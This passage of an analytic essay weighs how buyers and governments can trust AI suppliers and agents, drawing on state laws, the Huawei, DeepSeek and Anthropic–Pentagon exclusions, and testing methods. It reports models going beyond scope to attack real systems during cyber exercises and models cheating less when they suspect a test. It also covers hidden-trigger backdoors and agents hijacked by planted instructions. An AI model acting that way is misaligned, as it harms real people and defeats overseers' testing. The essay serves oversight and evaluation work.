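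| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Much as in California, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Much as in California | Not compulsory |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published July 2025 | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Adopt a safety framework, assign responsibility for risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | Evaluate the model and report to the EU's AI Office | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions |

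SB 53 uses model size to determine which developers it covers, but its central duty, to follow a published framework, applies to the developer. A large developer must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This partly addresses portfolio blindness, because the most dangerous model may be one the company has never sold.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California trusts developers to design their own risk management because they have much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. This approach generates evidence that lawmakers can use later. But a risk management framework is harder to verify than to publish, and California still needs to strengthen the institutions that evaluate AI.

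California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its requirements.

New York's duties also fall mainly on the developer. Ziosi describes the framework in Illinois as similar to California's. Connecticut's 2026 law provides for independent verification through the pilot programme that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, but the verifiers examine an AI system. A verifier could therefore confirm that a product meets the state's goals without examining the rest of the developer's work.

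Developers can use the voluntary EU Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its framework covers the company, but the independent evaluators it calls for examine the model. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators, who are still scarce, and found none.

The laws also differ in which risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms such as emotional dependence. They rate the California and New York laws as covering information security fully, misuse and unintended behaviour partly, and harms such as emotional dependence not at all. An auditor who checked only compliance with California's SB 53 might therefore have no reason to ask whether a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users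 to rely on it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

Mascellino describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

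These commitments are mostly about the company, and they cover training as well as released products. The accord is voluntary. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text says the steps may eventually belong in law.

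The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

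No date has been set for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies have promised to watch how models behave in "critical areas" without defining those areas, and face no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, but Faisal describes the December commitment as hiring an auditor to monitor the safety of the models, which is a different and possibly much narrower job.

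The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does allow this. Two companies could both meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor, even if one hired a firm to test its public chatbot from outside for three weeks and the other gave a team access to its staff, records and unreleased models for a year.

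Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and reports that state their scope and limits. The assurance levels could provide part of this. If each company published the level it had requested, the systems and risks in scope, and the report's due date, readers could tell the three-week test from the year-long audit before either produced a result.

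## Excluding a supplier whatever its product's test results

A buyer may accept that a product works and still refuse it because of who controls it. Suppose version 4.2 of the stroke detector passes every test the hospital sets, and a firm from a hostile country then buys the supplier. The software is the same as before, but the hospital might still remove it, for these reasons:

1. The test covered the detector as the supplier delivered it.
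2. The supplier can still change the detector through an update, switch it off, or copy the scans that pass through its servers.
3. No test of version 4.2 can show whether the supplier will do any of this.
4. The hospital's risk therefore depends partly on what the supplier wants, what its government can order it to do, and what access it has kept.

This argument from retained control also applies to well-meaning suppliers, because they can receive a secret court order or lose control of their servers to hackers. A supplier's motive matters less as its access shrinks, because a hostile supplier that cannot reach the hospital's copy has to do its damage before delivery.

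The supplier could train the detector to ignore strokes on any scan that carries a particular mark. If the mark occurs by chance on one scan in a million, a test on 3,000 scans has about a 0.3% chance of including it. A clean result would be almost no evidence against this risk, because the supplier can decide when the mark appears.

### Huawei

Britain tried for a decade to manage a supplier it did not trust, the Chinese telephone and broadband equipment maker Huawei, by inspecting its products. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with UK security clearances could read the company's source code and look for flaws in the products that British operators used. Huawei indirectly owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The board,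 led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), existed partly to check that this ownership did not affect the centre's work. In the 2020 review, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced any risks to national security. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" of this.

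One reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it read was the code running in the networks. Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so untidy that the inspectors could not reproduce the result. They also found poor engineering, such as 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions within the software for one type of mobile base station. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's engineers would have to find and fix every affected copy.

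These findings were about Huawei's competence. Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2019 that the board had ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects. But an attacker can use an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. According to Converge Digest, the board reported a flaw of "national significance" in 2020 and had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its repair programme. The centre's technical skill had improved in the meantime, but this had not made the board more confident, because much of what the inspectors found was bad.

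The government had other grounds for restricting Huawei and later excluding it. In January 2020 it classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, barred it from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The NCSC's reasons included the quality of Huawei's engineering, but also China's record of cyberattacks on Britain and a Chinese law under which Huawei could be ordered to help the state.

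In May 2020 the US cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

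So the ban depended on a forecast about products that the centre could not inspect because they did not yet exist, rather than on any finding that Huawei had sabotaged its equipment. The US and many Conservative MPs had also been pressing for a ban, so it is hard to tell how much the technical forecast contributed.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became widely known in January 2025 when it released the language model R1. Anyone can download the model's weights and run them. Most people use DeepSeek's app or website instead, and the company states in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China.

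Governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks, without waiting to find out how good its models were. Australia barred the company's products from government devices on 4 February, citing how much data the company collects and the possibility that a foreign government could order it to hand that data over. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it.

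Later that year, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's models. It compared three of them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security.

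The largest differences concerned security. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that an agent built on one of DeepSeek's models was 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions than agents built on the American models. When testers tried to bypass the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

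The tests and the bans deal with almost entirely different risks.

| Risk | Did CAISI's tests address it? | Does running the weights on the buyer's own computers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model does the work badly | Yes | No |
| Attackers can hijack an agent built on it | Yes | No |
| It repeats a government's narratives | Yes | No, though the buyer could retrain it |
| Chinese authorities can demand users' data | No | Yes, if the computers are outside China and send nothing back |
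| DeepSeek changes or withdraws the service | No | Yes, for the copy the buyer has |

Australia's reasons for banning DeepSeek depend largely on where the company has its servers and headquarters. They would be just as strong if DeepSeek released a model that beat every American rival on CAISI's benchmarks, but would largely disappear if it moved both to Sydney. The move would not make its agents any harder to hijack. A hospital that wants to run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines should therefore give more attention to the tests than to the bans, while a hospital whose staff use the app should consider both.

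CAISI's tests had a political setting too. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that when the tests came out, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". His department, which was responsible for the tests, also had an interest in the success of American AI companies. But because the weights are public, a sceptic in any country can repeat the tests and publish a different answer, whereas nobody can check in the same way what DeepSeek would do if Beijing demanded its records.

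### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Part of the case against Huawei and DeepSeek was that they are subject to Chinese law. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, after a disagreement over a contract.

The Pentagon had already examined both the company and its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes 18 months of vetting, after which Anthropic received clearance to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions made for national security work. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

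By then the two sides had been negotiating for months over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, which it wanted to use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits on military action and that no supplier should have a veto over operations.

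On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
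|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
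| Reason for the exclusion | Retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, examined what access Anthropic had kept. A four-page Pentagon memo had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not dispute, Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To update the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

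The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that many technology suppliers could try the same thing. Only the Pentagon's distrust was specific to Anthropic, and in the memo that distrust rested largely on the company's public statements. She also thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext. An official had written the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful, although the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

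The appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. They rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential term, and they found that Anthropic had received a fair chance to respond.

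Much of the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful control, which need not involve secrecy or bad intent. On that reading, the court had to consider what Anthropic does but not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

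The judges also drew different conclusions from similar events. Lin discussed a case in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation, but the record did not show that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and the company later confirmed that it had no objection. Lin did not see this as a sign that Anthropic was a saboteur. But a commander could reasonably be troubled by a supplier that asks such questions during a war, even if the supplier means no harm.

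The Pentagon can test the delivered model for refusals, although no test covers every order that someone might give in a war. The supplier's retained control matters more for future models. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If a new model were unacceptable, the Pentagon could keep the old one, but the field moves so fast that it might soon be using worse AI than its opponents.

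On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

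### Depending less on the supplier

A buyer that distrusts a supplier has options short of exclusion. Each of these measures removes some of the supplier's control.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Running fixed weights on the buyer's own computers | Remote shutdown, unannounced changes and copying of data | Anything the supplier trained into the weights before delivery |
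| Control over updates | A new version arriving before the buyer has tested it | An ageing product, and updates with flaws that tests miss |
| Escrow, in which a third party holds a copy and releases it if the supplier fails or withdraws | Loss of the product when the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support | Disputes over whether the conditions for release have been met, and the need for staff who can run it |
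| A second source, meaning another supplier whose product the buyer has already tested | Dependence on one company's goodwill | Higher costs, and causes that affect both suppliers |

The hospital can check the first measure for the stroke detector by disconnecting the computer from the internet and seeing whether the software keeps working. If the software stops after a day because it cannot reach the supplier's licence server, the supplier can still switch it off.

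Testing every update before installing it also delays urgent security fixes. The hospital could agree on a faster test for these fixes and keep the full test for changes to the model.

An escrow copy is useful only if someone can get it working. The hospital's agreement should cover the settings and supporting software as well as the weights, and its engineers should practise installing the copy once a year. Otherwise they may not discover that a file is missing until the supplier has closed.

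Second sources have a long history in electronics. In the early 1980s, Intel licensed its processor designs to AMD because IBM did not want to rely on one manufacturer for the chips in its personal computers. Suppose each of two stroke software suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting the hospital off in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. If both products run on the same developer's model, and that developer is the most likely cause of a cutoff, the chance could be close to 5%.

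The Pentagon already had two of these protections, because it used fixed models and decided when to replace them. Neither settled the dispute, which was mainly about which uses were permitted. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's two restrictions on use, but the restrictions still applied. A buyer with complete physical control of a model can still lack the legal right to use it as it wishes, and can get that right only through a different contract or a different supplier.

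### Could any evidence reverse an exclusion?

No product test can show that a supplier will never misuse its position. Critics of actor-based exclusion object that it is therefore a convenient cover for other motives. A government that wants to protect its own industry, or to punish a company that has criticised it, can cite security, and no test result can disprove its claim.

All three cases give the objection some support. The US, which pressed Britain to ban Huawei, was in a trade dispute with China. The department that tested DeepSeek wanted American companies to succeed. In Anthropic's case, a federal judge found that the government had retaliated against a critic. Commentators in Lawfare argued that the government did not need extraordinary powers to drop a supplier, since ordinary purchasing rules already allowed it.

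But the argument from retained control depends on claims that evidence other than product tests can refute. Engineers can check whether a supplier can access a product after delivery, lawyers can read the laws that bind the supplier, and its past conduct is on record. The Pentagon, for example, claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. That claim was wrong, and the government stopped defending it.

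The exclusion outlasted the claim, though, which is a warning sign. Jacovi and colleagues' test for whether trust is warranted can also be applied to distrust. If the buyer would distrust the supplier just as much after it lost all power to interfere, the distrust comes from something else. A buyer can also ask whether it would exclude another company with the same access and legal obligations. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair concern about a language model, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

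Governments have a good reason not to wait for proof of sabotage, because the first clear evidence might be a failed operation or a telephone network outage. Judges know less than generals about how likely that is, so it makes sense for a court to defer to the Pentagon's forecasts. Courts have much less reason to defer on whether a company has access to a deployed model, because an engineer can establish that in an afternoon.

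Both of the laws used against Anthropic require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found that the Pentagon had asserted this without discussing any alternatives. The government told her that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The memo had not mentioned this problem, and she noted that existing rules seemed to cover it. If a buyer must say which access worries it and why fixed weights or a second source would not be enough, others can check at least part of its reasoning.

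Whoever excludes a supplier should also say what would end the exclusion. Australia could tell DeepSeek that it would lift its ban if no foreign government could demand Australian users' data, and DeepSeek could try to arrange that. In Anthropic's case, the two court cases suggest different answers. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term, which suggests that accepting the term would have prevented the exclusion. But in the San Francisco case, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

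## When the AI system is itself treated as the actor

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the appeals court considered both Claude's behaviour and the company's. An AI system's own behaviour matters even more when it is an agent.

Suppose the hospital buys an agent that arranges follow-up care for stroke patients by reading discharge notes, booking scans and writing to patients. One evening it needs to find a patient a scan within the next week, but every slot is full. The booking system allows the agent either to report the problem to a clerk or to cancel somebody else's appointment. The hospital can judge the company that made the agent, but nobody from the company will be watching when the agent makes this choice.

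If the hospital had hired a clerk for this work, her manager would ask whether he could trust her. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to ask that about the AI agent.

### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Annette Baier bases trust on goodwill, and Katherine Hawley bases it on commitment. On either account, if an AI system has no goodwill and cannot make commitments, people can rely on it but not trust it.

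Mark Ryan made this argument in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He accepts that AI meets a "rational" account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction based on past performance, but he considers this reliance, not trust. He also thinks that talk of trusting AI does harm because it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the hospital says that it trusted the agent and the agent failed, people may overlook the developer who never tested the agent on a full schedule and the manager who let it cancel appointments.

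Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, reply that reliance, as philosophers define it, assumes a regularity that complex AI systems often lack. They think the concept of trust can apply to AI, even though AI has no motives or commitments, because trust involves uncertainty. But uncertainty alone can't be enough, since a farmer may be very unsure whether it will rain without trusting the clouds. Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also point out that people often know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust, which leaves them open to harm. That is a good reason to study this trust, but it doesn't show that it is appropriate.

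Another objection to Ryan's view concerns distrust. Hawley held that distrusting someone, unlike merely not trusting them, involves moral criticism. If AI is the wrong kind of thing to trust, it is also the wrong kind of thing to distrust. A woman whose loan application an algorithm unfairly rejected would then lose a natural way to complain about it. Ryan could answer that the woman can call the algorithm unfair and distrust the bank that chose it. This answer works well if she knows who chose the algorithm, but less well if software from six companies contributed to the decision.

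Other philosophers have looked for a kind of trust that does not require goodwill. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" and survey the candidates for that factor. One candidate is the contract that Jacovi and colleagues use, although the developer is obliged to keep it. Philip Nickel uses the system's function instead. On his account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something important and believes it ought to serve its purpose. If it fails, she blames the designers.

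People can be entitled to expect something of a device even when nobody is to blame for its failure. A pacemaker ought to keep a steady rhythm, and a patient whose pacemaker stops has lost something she was entitled to expect, even if an investigation finds that nobody was careless. This is the best answer to the objection that if the designers get the blame, they are the ones the doctor trusted.

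*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) starts from the premise that most people are subject to AI without choosing to use it, often without knowing, and could not check each system even if they knew. People manage similar problems elsewhere by trusting institutions. For example, a patient infers from a white coat in a hospital that the wearer is a doctor, and trusts that somebody enforces the rules about who may practise. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust in AI would also have to be trust in institutions, based on rules for AI companies and visible enforcement. They think the public has good reason not to trust AI until regulators can hold the companies to account.

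Ryan could accept all of this and still deny that anyone trusts an AI system, because the public would be trusting lawmakers, inspectors and courts. Knowles and Richards would probably not object, since they are explaining the only kind of trust they think most people can have. Their account is less useful to a hospital choosing between two agents under the same rules.

*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) treats an AI system as embedded in an institution, and calls it trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. The account covers only decisions about whether a person qualifies for some benefit or harm, which would include a loan. A lending system might have to take into account that an applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital. The account is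 meant to avoid a dilemma. If only full moral agents can be trustworthy, "trustworthy AI" makes no sense, but if reliability is enough, a good hammer is trustworthy too.

One objection is that it may be the bank's staff who respond to that fact, while the model only supplies a score. Purves and colleagues could answer that the applicant deals with the staff and the model together and cannot see which of them took her illness into account. But if the bank later replaces those staff with a second model, its customers will need to know whether it was the staff or the first model.

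For someone deciding whether to use an agent, much of this dispute is about words. Ryan and Nickel disagree about whether anyone can trust AI, but both hold people responsible when it fails. The hospital has to find out what its booking agent will do when every slot is full, and it can do that without deciding whether the agent could betray it.

### Skill and behaviour over a long task

Manzini and colleagues define an AI assistant's agency as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions over an extended period to meet a user's general goal, when the user has not specified each action. This definition does not assume that the assistant has intentions. The stroke detector has almost no agency in this sense, because it scores each scan separately and a mistake on one does not affect the next. But if the booking agent wrongly concludes on Monday that a patient has moved away, it may keep cancelling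 her appointments all week.

They also distinguish users' trust in the assistant from their trust in its developer, and consider the competence and alignment of each. Alignment here means that the assistant's or developer's aims fit the user's. The booking agent could be highly competent and still pursue early appointments in a way the hospital would never approve. The developer could also be competent but have tuned the agent to favour clinics that pay the developer a commission.

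Capability tests, which measure what a system can do, therefore need to be supplemented with propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. To test the booking agent's capability, the hospital could give it the cases of 500 past patients and count the correct bookings. To test its propensity to cancel other people's scans, the hospital could fill a practice schedule, leave the cancel function available, and count how often the agent uses it.

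In a capability test, the tester wants the system's best performance, so hints and repeated attempts can be fair. But in a propensity test, a hint such as "remember not to cancel anything" would spoil the result unless the agent will also get that hint in real use.

METR (2026) is an example of a capability evaluation. In September, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR assessed what the model could contribute to AI research. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It also thought, with some uncertainty, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. A buyer could not tell from these findings whether the model would stay within its instructions.

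Greater capability can make a bad propensity more dangerous. The expected number of harmful outcomes is the number of tasks, multiplied by the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a developer replaces one agent with another that is both better behaved and more skilful:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a harmful shortcut | In 2% of tasks | In 1% of tasks |
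| Attempt succeeds | 5% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Harmful outcomes in 10,000 tasks | 10 | 60 |

The newer agent attempts half as many shortcuts but causes six times as many harmful outcomes. A hospital pleased with its skill would probably also give it more tasks and wider access, which would increase both the number of failures and the damage from each.

More capable systems can also be safer, because some harm comes from misunderstanding. But a buyer should not assume that a propensity result for one model applies to its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment the possibility that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

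### The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. The cases show how skill and bad propensities can combine. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

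When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and they found that the three models they studied in depth differed.

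| Model | What it stated about its target | What affected its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | That the target was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real | Stronger hints that the target was real made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | That the target was a real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
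| An internal research model | That it was on a copy of the internet, until it recognised its mistake | It stopped once it recognised the mistake, but in most reruns it continued |

Anthropic identified two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. "Reckless" describes an actor, but researchers can measure recklessness as Anthropic defines it without deciding whether Claude has commitments or goodwill. A model without the skill to break into anything could have been just as reckless but done far less damage.

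Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the exercise. It thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic has an interest in reaching this conclusion about its own product, but it has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. The assessment also includes findings unfavourable to the company, such as the failure of its pre-release tests to warn of misalignment this severe.

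Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as was its normal practice then, so a configuration mistake cannot fully explain this kind of behaviour.

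### Evaluation awareness

After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them and tested newer models in the simulations. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

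The stroke detector scores a scan the same way whether it comes from a laboratory or a patient, so it does not raise this difficulty. An agent takes in much more of its surroundings and may notice signs of a test, such as patients' names that look invented or records that all date from yesterday. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Products could behave differently under test long before language models existed. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a language model can learn to treat tests differently without its developer intending it.

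In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model were fully invariant, its awareness would not matter to the assessor.

In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. The figure does not measure how often the model was sure of this or how often it behaved differently as a result, and it may not apply to other tests or models.

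Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. In 43% of them, evidence linked the model's treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the model's awareness.

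The rule of three, described earlier for the stroke detector, shows what is at stake. Suppose the booking agent completes 300 practice runs without once cancelling another patient's scan. If it behaves the same way in use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of doing so is about 1%. Now suppose it considered that it might be in a test in 96% of the runs, and that this could completely change its behaviour. Only the other 12 runs are evidence about what it does when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs support a bound of only about 22%:

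1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

This calculation is pessimistic. If the agent also suspects a test during most of its real work, the other 288 runs are relevant too. Mythos 5, for example, stated that it was in a simulation while acting on real systems. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the suspicion arises in real use as well as in tests, and how it affects the agent's behaviour.

The most direct way to measure the difference is to change only the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment that gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have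 underestimated its rate of cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of almost five. The experiment used a single, very artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that correctly concludes nobody is at risk might do things in a simulation that it would never do to real people. A developer could use this to explain away almost any bad result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own incident, gives a good reason not to accept this excuse. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers recommend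 that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5. The two explanations are better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. A buyer could expect an improvement due to training to continue in use, but not one that depends on the model recognising the test.

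More realistic tests would help, though models may get better at recognising those too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* therefore describes oversight that goes beyond testing to include auditing models for worrying propensities before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A hospital could similarly let the booking agent propose appointments for a month while clerks make the actual bookings. The patients would be real, so the agent would have fewer clues that this was a test.

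### Treating a model as an insider

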